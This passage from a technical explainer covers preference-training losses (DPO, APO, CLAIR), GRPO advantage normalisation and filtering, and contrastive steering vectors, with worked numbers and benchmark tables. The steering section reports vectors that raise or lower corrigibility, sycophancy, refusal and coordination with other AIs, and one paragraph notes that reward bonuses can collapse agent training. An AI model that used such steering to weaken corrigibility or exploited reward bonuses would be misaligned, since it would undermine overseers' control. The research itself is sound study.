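On Llama, DPO gained the most in conversation but lost eight points in mathematics. The imitation term protected mathematics but removed much of the conversational gain, and BNF fell in between. On Mistral, BNF beat DPO in conversation but did worse in mathematics, so BNF doesn't always preserve reasoning better than DPO. With one answer deleted from every pair, BNF still raised Llama's scores to 49.3 on Arena-Hard and 80.1 on GSM8K.

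### Matching a reward model's gap

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model that DPO removed. They train the policy with a squared loss:

(r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β(g − g_ref))²

This method sets each pair's target gap to the reward model's estimate of how much better one answer is, whereas IPO gives every pair the same target. The reward model's scores are finite, so no target gap is infinite. But a single pair still constrains only the gap, as under DPO and IPO, so both answers' probabilities can fall together.

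This loss needs no human labels, so a developer can add more pairs by sampling new answers, scoring them and comparing them with the old ones. The added pairs can determine how much probability the preferred answer gets. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible answer, the best policy is the one RLHF would find. They suggest reusing the pairs in the preference dataset, which takes less work but loses most of that coverage.

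One version of the method adds an anchor, the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, which is the reverse of the direction used in RLHF. It grows without limit as the policy's probability for any answer that the reference model writes approaches zero. If the other answers keep their relative proportions, it is 1.08 for policy A, 0.86 for B and 4.78 for C. So it discourages extreme policies like C but doesn't favour A over B.

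The experiments tested robustness to biased data more than displacement. Fisch and colleagues built summarisation datasets in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time, then judged the trained models with a separate reward model that tended to favour length. When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every version that matched a reward model beat both DPO and IPO. The benefit was modest on a dataset of helpful conversations with no planted bias, where the best version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

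*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) uses a reward model only to weight each pair in the ordinary DPO loss. The weights change the gap that training aims for between the preferred and rejected answers, but they do not constrain either answer's own probability.

### When the preferred answer should become less likely

Raising the preferred answer's probability is a mistake if the model already writes something better, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warned. Suppose the preferred answer in the earlier example scores 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6 and all the others 9. The model's average score is 8.40 before training, 8.01 under policy A and 8.97 under policy B. Policy A raises the preferred answer's probability, as most of the repairs above encourage, but takes that probability mainly from better answers. If the other answers scored 5 instead, the averages would be 6.00 before training, 7.73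 under A and 5.09 under B, and A would be the right choice.

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) makes the developer choose. It has two main versions:

APO-zero: −σ(s(y)) + σ(s(y′))

APO-down: σ(s(y)) − σ(s(y) − s(y′))

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It is equivalent to KTO's loss with z₀ fixed at zero. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one more. Both losses are zero before training. With β at 1, APO-zero gives a loss of −0.52 for policy A and −0.08 for policy B, while APO-down gives −0.16 for A and −0.82 for B. APO-down does not specify which answers should gain the lost probability, so it relies on the model's other answers being good.

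D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four sets of pairs, all for the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the change in points on the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints. The model scored 40.5% before this training.

| Source of the pairs | Imitating the preferred answer | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
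|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker ones | +0.42 | +2.85 | +1.26 | +3.52 |
| The model itself | +2.55 | +2.71 | +2.19 | +3.06 |
| The model's answer and a light revision by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.92 | +2.77 | +4.39 | −3.61 |
| The model's answer and a fresh answer by GPT-4 Turbo | +2.73 | −4.40 | −12.02 | +0.16 |

In the first row, where about 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, APO-down helped most, and the two losses that explicitly raise the preferred answer's probability helped least. With GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, which were usually better than the model's own answers, APO-zero was best and APO-down made the model worse. Both results fit the 8, 6 and 9 example. The second row is less clear, because APO-down had the better average but APO-zero produced the best single checkpoint.

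### Pairs that differ in fewer ways

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call the light revisions contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). In one pair, Llama wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected this to three and kept most of the answer's outline. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fresh answer.

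The preferred answers in both kinds of pair came from the same strong model, yet APO-zero gained 4.39 points on one kind and lost 12.02 on the other. Besides accuracy, a fresh answer may differ from Llama's in tone, length and layout, and a model can lower its contrastive loss by learning any of those differences. The answers' probabilities followed similar paths during training on both datasets, so a developer watching only the probabilities would have missed the difference in results.

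CLAIR might cause displacement, because shared wording can make the two answers' gradients overlap. DPO's behaviour on CLAIR pairs is consistent with this. It first raised the probability of the preferred answers, as APO-zero does, but then moved towards the lower probabilities typical of APO-down. It also produced a smaller gain than APO-zero. A minimal revision removes confounds, but the developer may still need an anchor to keep the preferred answer likely.

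### Pairs the model wrote itself

Another option is to train on pairs of answers the model wrote itself (on-policy) instead of answers from elsewhere (off-policy). In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tried all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy preferred and rejected answers on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. For the off-policy pairs, the preferred answers were the dataset's official solutions, and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the trained model's solutions full marks.

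| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs written entirely by the model worked best both times. The larger model also improved with entirely off-policy pairs, and did better with those than with either mixture. The two responses in a mixed pair have different authors, so their styles differ in ways unrelated to correctness. This is a confound, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

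Yan and colleagues favour an explanation based on the rejected answer's starting probability. The DPO loss is π(y | x)/π(y′ | x) times as steep in the rejected answer's probability as in the preferred answer's. That ratio is 3 at the start of the earlier example, and would be 300 if the rejected answer had a probability of 0.001. On-policy rejected answers start out more likely, so training takes longer to push them down to where the loss is steep. In a toy model with ten possible answers, when both answers started at 12% instead of 2%, the preferred answers' probabilities peaked higher and less probability leaked to answers outside the pairs. But this steepness cannot be the whole cause, because the loss is equally steep in the two log-probabilities.

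### How good the preferred answers need to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7% before training. When the best answer was always preferred, the win rate after training was between 33.6% and 36.5%, depending on which answer was rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, the win rate after training rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the preferred answer improved from second-worst to best.

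The gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers mattered much less than the quality of the preferred answers. With the same preferred answers, nearly doubling the gap in reward, from 1.92 to 3.54, raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. Better preferred answers with about the same gap raised it from 24.3% to 33.0%. The pattern was weaker on other benchmarks, and training on a second dataset lowered the model's IFEval score no matter which answers the researchers paired.

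Better preferred answers help more, but weak ones can still help, so these results are compatible with the delta learning hypothesis. That is Geng and colleagues' name for their finding that pairs of weak answers can improve a model even when imitating the better ones makes it worse. The first row of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern, with DPO gaining 2.85 points and imitation only 0.42. Even in Pan and colleagues' experiment, preferring the second-worst answer to the worst doubled the starting win rate.

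A formula that Pan and colleagues derive shows when weak pairs should work. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers in the data, and the two answers in each pair are independent draws, DPO's best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

Suppose a model's answers are 60% good, 30% fair and 10% poor, and β is 1. The preferred answers come from a weaker model and are 20% good, 50% fair and 30% poor. The result depends on where the rejected answers come from:

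| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Preferred answers | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Rejected answers from an even weaker model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Best policy with those rejected answers | 69% | 29% | 3% |
| Best policy with rejected answers from the model itself | 20% | 50% | 30% |

If the rejected answers come from an even weaker model, good answers are twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, so the model learns to write more of them, even though it already wrote them far more often than they appear among the preferred answers. If the rejected answers come from the model itself, π_l equals π_ref and the two cancel, so the contrast objective becomes imitation and produces an exact copy of the weaker model that wrote the preferred answers.

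Pan and colleagues find nearly the same thing when the model keeps generating new rejected answers during training. The gradient of log π averages to zero over the model's own samples because the model's probabilities always add up to one. When β is small, almost all that remains is the part of the gradient that raises the probability of the preferred answers. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the same preferred answers.

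So weak pairs can help when both answers come from outside the model and differ in the same way as the model's own better and worse answers. But the formula assumes that the data cover everything the model can write. If the pairs contain only 8s and 6s, the ratio for a 9 is zero divided by zero, so the data do not determine whether 9s should become more or less likely. An imitation term or APO-zero tends to make 9s less likely, while APO-down leaves room for them to gain probability. Otherwise the outcome depends on how the model generalises from the difference between an 8 and a 6. It may learn to make fewer mistakes than either answer did, or it may exaggerate a superficial difference far beyond anything in the data, as happened when Geng and colleagues used pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two.

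## Reinforcement learning that scores answers against their group

A fixed set of preference pairs contains no information about how good any other answers are. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids this problem by having the model write new answers throughout training. The AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, where a program can check whether a final answer is right.

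### From rewards to updates

For each question, a GRPO step works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker or reward model gives each answer a reward. In mathematics this is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (SD). The result is the answer's advantage.
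4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

| Rewards in a group of eight | Mean | SD | Advantage of the higher-scoring answers | Advantage of the rest |
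|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 1s, four 0s | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Two 1s, six 0s | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One 1, seven 0s | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One 0.1, seven 0s | 0.0125 | 0.0331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The last two rows have identical advantages because subtracting the mean removes the rewards' level and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. The update is therefore the same whether the best answer is perfect or only slightly less bad than the others.

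This can cause trouble when a developer adds a small bonus, worth up to 0.1, for something easier than getting the answer right. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the bonus barely changes the advantages. If every answer is wrong, only the bonus makes their rewards differ, and the division makes the advantages as large as they would be in a mixed group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that this can make AI agents' training collapse. Removing the division or discarding groups in which every attempt failed can prevent the collapse, according to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026).

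Dividing by the SD also magnifies noise, such as the gap between two equally good answers that a reward model might score 0.71 and 0.72 by chance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a reward model did the scoring, but made little difference when rewards were free of noise.

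### The contrast inside the update

For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update exactly. If k of G answers are correct, the SD is √(k(G − k))/G. Each correct answer has an advantage of (G − k)/(G × SD), and each wrong one has −k/(G × SD). The update averages the answers' log-probability gradients, each multiplied by its advantage, so the total weight on the correct answers is

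k(G − k) / (G² × SD) = SD

The wrong answers have the same total weight with the opposite sign. With two correct answers out of eight, for example, both totals are 0.433. The whole update is therefore

SD × (average gradient of correct answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

A DPO step has the same form, with one preferred and one rejected answer in place of the averages.

In *When Right Meets Wrong*, Li, Lan and Qi (2026) write the objective itself as a contrast. Each answer's weight is its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The objective is the average weight of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by the SD. GRPO also clips these weights, typically at 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, so moving a weight past its limit doesn't raise the objective further. One group can therefore raise the objective by at most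 0.4 × SD. But the weights return to 1 whenever the model writes a new batch, so clipping limits how far the model moves on each batch, not in total.

Dividing by the SD also changes how much weight each question gets. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, multiplies the contrast by SD² instead of SD. A question with one correct answer out of eight has 44% of the weight of an evenly split one under Dr. GRPO, compared with 66% under GRPO. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions and found that the hardest quarter averaged a 99% solve rate with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Each simulated question had its own single adjustable number, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a language model.

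### Groups of two

If the group's only purpose is to supply a contrast, two answers should be enough. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It Takes Two*. When one answer is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. If both are right or both are wrong, the pair has no effect. The size of the difference between their rewards doesn't matter because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference.

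A single pair is a very rough guide to how hard a question is, but the errors average out. Suppose the model solves a question 25% of the time. A correct answer gets +1 if its partner is wrong and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.75. A wrong answer gets −1 if its partner is correct and 0 otherwise, which averages −0.25. Dr. GRPO would give the same values in a very large group, so using pairs also removes GRPO's extra emphasis on very hard and very easy questions.

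Wu and colleagues compared groups of two and sixteen answers on three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using the same number of passes over the questions. Training with groups of two used 0.15 million answers instead of 1.2 million, took 21% as long, and reached 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen. But the models already had some of that performance before training. Averaged over all the runs and five mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 22.4% to 38.3% with groups of two and to 39.4% with groups of sixteen, so groups of two kept about 94% of the improvement. One 1.5-billion-parameter model lost more on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts was 46.8% with groups of two and 56.4% with groups of sixteen.

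The paper's full title calls GRPO "secretly DPO". *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this claim: without clipping, both methods update the model along the same differences between correct and wrong answers, but with different positive weights. DPO gives a pair less weight as the model's preference for the correct answer grows relative to the reference model's, while two-answer GRPO gives the same weight to every newly sampled pair with one correct and one wrong answer.

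Adding a DPO-style loss to GRPO can therefore still change the result. In *AMIR-GRPO*, Yari and Koto (2026) formed pairs within each group from answers whose rewards differed by more than a set amount. After training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B scored about the same on new GSM8K problems as it did with ordinary GRPO (83.4% against 83.6%), but higher on LiveMathBench (23.1% against 19.0%). Yari and Koto added the loss partly to correct a length bias. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token one gets.

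### What fresh sampling changes

DPO could not distinguish policy A from policy B, which gave the preferred answer a probability of only 0.03. If that answer were the only correct one and a model trained with GRPO reached policy B, about 22% of groups of eight sampled answers would include it. In those groups, training would raise the probability of the correct answer and lower the probabilities of the sampled wrong answers, including those that appear in no fixed preference pair.

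This works because, as with DPO on newly generated rejected answers, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over everything the model might write. If p is the total probability of correct answers, then

p × (average gradient of correct answers) + (1 − p) × (average gradient of wrong answers) = 0

The two averages therefore point in opposite directions, and moving along their difference raises p. The gradients of a single DPO pair, by contrast, can point the same way, which is how a preferred answer loses probability. Each GRPO update contrasts answers within a group, but over many groups the updates raise the overall probability of answering correctly. The rewards still have to be accurate, since training with a checker that accepts bad answers would make those more likely too.

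The reference model also matters less as an anchor. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty because a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. It also checks final answers directly instead of using a learned reward model, which the policy might exploit.

Fresh sampling can correct only what appears in the samples. If the correct answer's probability fell to one in a million, nearly every group would contain only wrong answers, and the model would get no signal to recover. Even in mixed groups, training penalises only the wrong answers that were sampled. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that a model may learn to avoid those particular answers instead of wrong answers in general.

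The downward push may also have a different role when the samples are fresh. Wang and colleagues found that it could help DPO reach its final answers on unfamiliar prompts, but they saw no lasting effect of this kind in PPO or GRPO, where it partly offset the upward push towards the final answers. They suggest that this keeps the model exploring alternatives, some of which may earn higher rewards.

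### Groups with identical scores

If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group get the same score is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, this is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems, using solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. Larger groups help, but for 11.2% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

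The problem grows as the model improves, because more groups become entirely correct. Fewer questions then contribute to each training step, and the updates become noisier. DAPO's solution, dynamic sampling, discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%, four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling brought it to 50%. They added the changes one after another, so the eight-point gain might have been different without the other four. Although each batch required more answers, training reached the same performance sooner.

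Wu and colleagues found that resampling also helped groups of two, which need it more often because half of all pairs have identical scores when the model solves a question half the time. In a longer GRPO run on the MATH dataset, groups of two with resampling outperformed groups of sixteen and took less time.

The filter has to check correctness, not the total reward. If the reward includes a small bonus, eight wrong answers can have different totals, so a filter on the total may keep groups in which the bonus is the only signal. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* examines this failure in software that lets developers choose what the filter checks.

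Discarding groups also throws away correct answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead adds artificial answers with zero reward to groups that are entirely correct. In a group of eight correct answers, adding one artificial answer gives each correct answer an advantage of about +0.35, and adding eight gives each correct answer +1. But the paper finds that a larger advantage does not necessarily improve performance.

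### Bias in the groups that remain

When a group mixes correct and wrong answers, its accuracy is a biased estimate of how often the model solves the question. If the model solves it 5% of the time, a mixed group of eight has an accuracy of at least 12.5%, and the average is 14.9%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this bias gives too little weight to correct answers to hard questions and too small a penalty to wrong answers to easy ones. In the 5% example, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation averages 0.83, while its reward minus the true solve rate is 0.95.

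It is less clear how much this bias matters in practice. Yang and colleagues note that the baseline is unbiased over all groups, including groups whose answers all score the same. Nearly all the shortfall from 0.95 to 0.83 arises because each answer counts towards its own group's mean, which multiplies its expected advantage by 7/8. Bay and Yearick show that this factor is the same for right and wrong answers, so a higher learning rate can make up for it.

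The correction keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. On questions where the model's accuracy is below this estimate, it strengthens the push towards correct answers and weakens the push away from wrong ones. On easier questions it does the opposite. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B. For the smaller model, accuracy on the hardest questions in one benchmark rose by 3.4 points, while accuracy on easier ones hardly changed. These gains could come from emphasising hard questions, whether or not the original estimate was at fault.

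### Correct answers that resemble wrong ones

Likelihood displacement also has a counterpart in GRPO. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, generated eight answers to each of several mathematics questions and kept the groups that contained both correct and wrong answers. Starting from the original model each time, they performed one GRPO update on each group and measured how the log-probabilities of the correct answers changed. Many of these log-probabilities barely rose, and a significant share fell for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Without the push against wrong answers, the gains on many questions were several times larger.

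The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many of the primes below 30 are odd. A wrong solution listed the primes correctly but later left out 29, giving eight instead of nine. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalised the correct steps along with the mistake. The correct solution contained similar steps, so its probability rose less than it otherwise would have.

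The model didn't necessarily become less likely to solve those questions. Averaged over the groups it could draw, a small GRPO step raises the total probability of correct answers to the question, even if some particular solutions become less likely. Removing the downward push entirely, by training only on the correct answers, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five benchmarks from 41.1% with ordinary GRPO to 39.8%.

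Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty only on those tokens in wrong answers that, if fully penalized, would most lower the probability of the correct answers. They estimated this effect from the similarity of hidden states and of the model's prediction errors.

| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
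| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

Correct answers gained more probability under this method, but the evidence that it improves performance is weaker. Some of the benchmarks are small, and the largest improvement, for Qwen2.5-3B, depends on a rise from 35.0% to 47.5% on one of the small ones. That model's scores fell on two of the other four benchmarks.

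The same problem affects agents that use search tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) shows that a correct sequence of actions is more likely to lose probability when wrong sequences resemble it or when the model already gives the wrong sequences low probability. Fresh sampling makes very unlikely wrong answers rarer in the training data, but it can make wrong answers that closely resemble right ones more common, because the same model writes both.

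## Steering vectors computed from contrast pairs

Preference losses and GRPO change a model's weights, whereas a steering vector only shifts the model's hidden states while it generates text. Developers can compute the vector by subtracting the hidden states for one side of the contrast pairs from those for the other, so it includes any consistent difference between the two sides.

### From pairs to a vector

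The best-studied method is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Write contrast pairs for a behaviour, such as refusing requests. Each pair is usually a multiple-choice question followed by one of two answers. In an example from *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), "(A)" matches the behaviour and "(B)" does not.
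2. Run the model on both versions and record the hidden state at one layer, at the answer token.
3. Subtract the hidden state for the non-matching answer from the one for the matching answer, and average the results over all pairs.
4. While the model writes, add a multiple of this average to its hidden states at the same layer.

In symbols, the vector s and the edit are

s = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)]

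h → h + λs

where x is the question, y the matching answer, y′ the other answer and λ the strength. A negative λ steers away from the behaviour.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) measured how CAA changed the probability that Gemma-2-9B gave to the matching answer. It used 50 new questions per behaviour and reported the result for the better of two steering strengths in each direction.

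| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Sycophancy | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Hallucination | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an earlier method, Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts expressing a property and its opposite, such as love and hate. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) covers both methods with one formula, in which a single pair gives an average over one difference.

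The number of pairs matters because the difference from a single pair contains a lot of incidental detail. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors built from different random samples of the same data using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors varied widely with 5 to 30 samples, but their cosine similarity was above 0.99 with 200 to 500.

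Representation engineering, a third approach, replaces the average with the principal component of the differences, which is the line along which they are largest. The result can be very different from the average. For example, if two pairs have differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), but the principal component is (0, 1), the direction in which the two differences have opposite signs. A principal component also has no sign, so the developer has to decide which end of the line is positive. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this method on Gemma-2-9B and found that it did slightly worse than CAA on all four of the paper's benchmarks.

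### What subtraction leaves in the vector

Taking the difference within each pair largely cancels the question's topic and wording, but leaves any confound that points the same way in every pair. Suppose the concept contributes (1, 0) to each difference and the answer letter contributes (0, 2), because the matching answer is always "(A)". The steering vector is then (1, 2), whose cosine similarity with the concept is only 0.45. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not remove the confound.

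Swapping the letters in half the pairs would cancel the letter's effect on the average. The letter then contributes (0, 2) to one half and (0, −2) to the other, so the average is (1, 0). Assigning letters at random is nearly as good, since with 100 pairs the leftover letter component is typically about 0.2.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a real vector's effect comes from the answer letter. They used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours labelled as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They computed vectors with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. A vector that controls the judgement should favour whichever letter now stands for the intended label. The table shows how far steering moved the log-probability gap between two options, averaged over four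 models, with the effect of random vectors subtracted.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

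The vectors followed the letter more than the meaning under every new assignment. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3 weakened the letter effect but did not remove it. A vector that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3. Gao and colleagues isolated the part of each vector that most directly affects the choice between letters. This part made up 15% of the vector's squared length and produced 96% of the letter effect. Removing it did not make the rest of the vector follow the meaning better. When they recorded the hidden states before the model had processed the answer options, the letter effect almost vanished.

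The strength of the confound varies by model and dataset. When the researchers varied the letters and the order of the options together, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter, unlike the other three models. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that rates actions as bad, OK or good, the vectors followed the meaning more under all five new assignments. So a developer has to test each vector with something other than a multiple-choice score on the original letters. Gao and colleagues also applied the published CAA vectors to open-ended questions on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in free text, while the sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern.

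Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced topic as a confound in the training data for ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a steered model must work a concept, such as apple trees, into its answers. They compared a training set with a natural mix of topics to one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. Their basic vector was each concept's average hidden state minus the average over all the concepts. With the skewed data, its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, a drop of 46%. Subtracting the known topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic component caused the drop.

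A developer usually doesn't know the confound's direction. Xenos and colleagues propose contrastive covariance steering, which finds directions along which the target concept's hidden states lie far from the common centre while those of the other concepts stay close to it. Suppose the average squared distance from the centre along the concept axis is 1.0 for the target and 0.2 for the others, while along the topic axis it is 4 for the target and 5 for the others. The differences are 0.8 and −1, so the method keeps the concept axis and discards the topic axis. On the skewed data, the method's vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the topic and scored 0.543, 88% of its score on balanced data.

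This works because the other concepts' examples also vary in topic. If a feature, such as a particular layout, appeared only in the target's examples, the method would keep that feature because it could not separate it from the concept.

### The best classifier and the best steering direction

A developer could also train a linear classifier on the same hidden states and use its weights as the steering vector. These weights may separate the two groups better than the average difference does but steer the model less well.

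Suppose hidden states have two features. Positive and negative examples differ on average by δ = (1, 0), so only the first feature carries the concept. Within each group both features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The optimal linear classifier multiplies δ by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ:

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22)

| Direction | Distance between the groups' averages, in standard deviations | Accuracy of the best cut-off |
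|---|---|---|
| Average difference, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 69% |
| Classifier weights, (2.78, −2.22) | 1.67 | 80% |

The second feature does not encode the concept, but it shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting it removes that shared noise, much as subtracting a recording of background hum makes a voice easier to hear. Intervening along w, however, needlessly lowers the second feature. Moving a typical negative example along w until its first feature has risen by 1 also lowers its second by 0.8, which leaves the example 1.33 standard deviations from the centre of the positive group. Adding δ instead would put the example exactly at the centre.

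Neuroscientists have the same problem when they interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) contrasts a surgeon, who needs to know where in the brain a function originates, with a device that only has to decode a patient's mental state accurately. Classifier weights work for the device but may mislead the surgeon. In *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models* (2014), the same researchers call such weights extraction filters. A pattern instead describes how the signal appears in the measurements. For the classifier above, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern: Σ(2.78, −2.22) = (1, 0).

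In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Nora Belrose argued that the average difference, δ, is the best direction for editing a yes-or-no concept in the worst case. The worst case matters because the developer doesn't know how later layers use the hidden state. Suppose they read the concept with a linear score, v · h + b, that predicts it better than a constant guess. With the usual convex losses, this is possible only if the score is higher on average for positive examples than for negative ones, so v · δ must be positive. Adding δ therefore raises every such score, while adding a vector in any other direction would lower some of them. In the example, v = (0.4, 0.6) predicts the concept better than chance. Adding δ raises its score by 0.4, whereas adding the classifier's weights lowers it by 0.22.

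The argument applies only to linear readouts and doesn't address confounds. For example, if the same answer letter always accompanies the concept, δ includes the letter as well as the concept.

Pham and colleagues compared steering along the average difference with steering along the optimal classifier's direction in two models, and the average difference worked better overall. They point out that the two directions coincide when the hidden states vary equally in all directions. They attribute the result to the fact that estimating the covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating an average. A hidden state with 3,584 entries, as in Qwen2.5-7B, has more than six million distinct variances and covariances. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the classifier's direction would still have worked less well if it had been estimated perfectly.

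### How often steering has the opposite effect

Braun and colleagues tested CAA on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama-2-7B-Chat with 250 training and 500 test questions per dataset. They measured how steering changed the gap between the logits of the matching and non-matching answers. On average, steering moved the gap in the intended direction, but it moved the gap the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

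Seven training prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself, all gave positive average effects of similar size. Yet vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, so quite different directions can be about equally effective at steering a behaviour.

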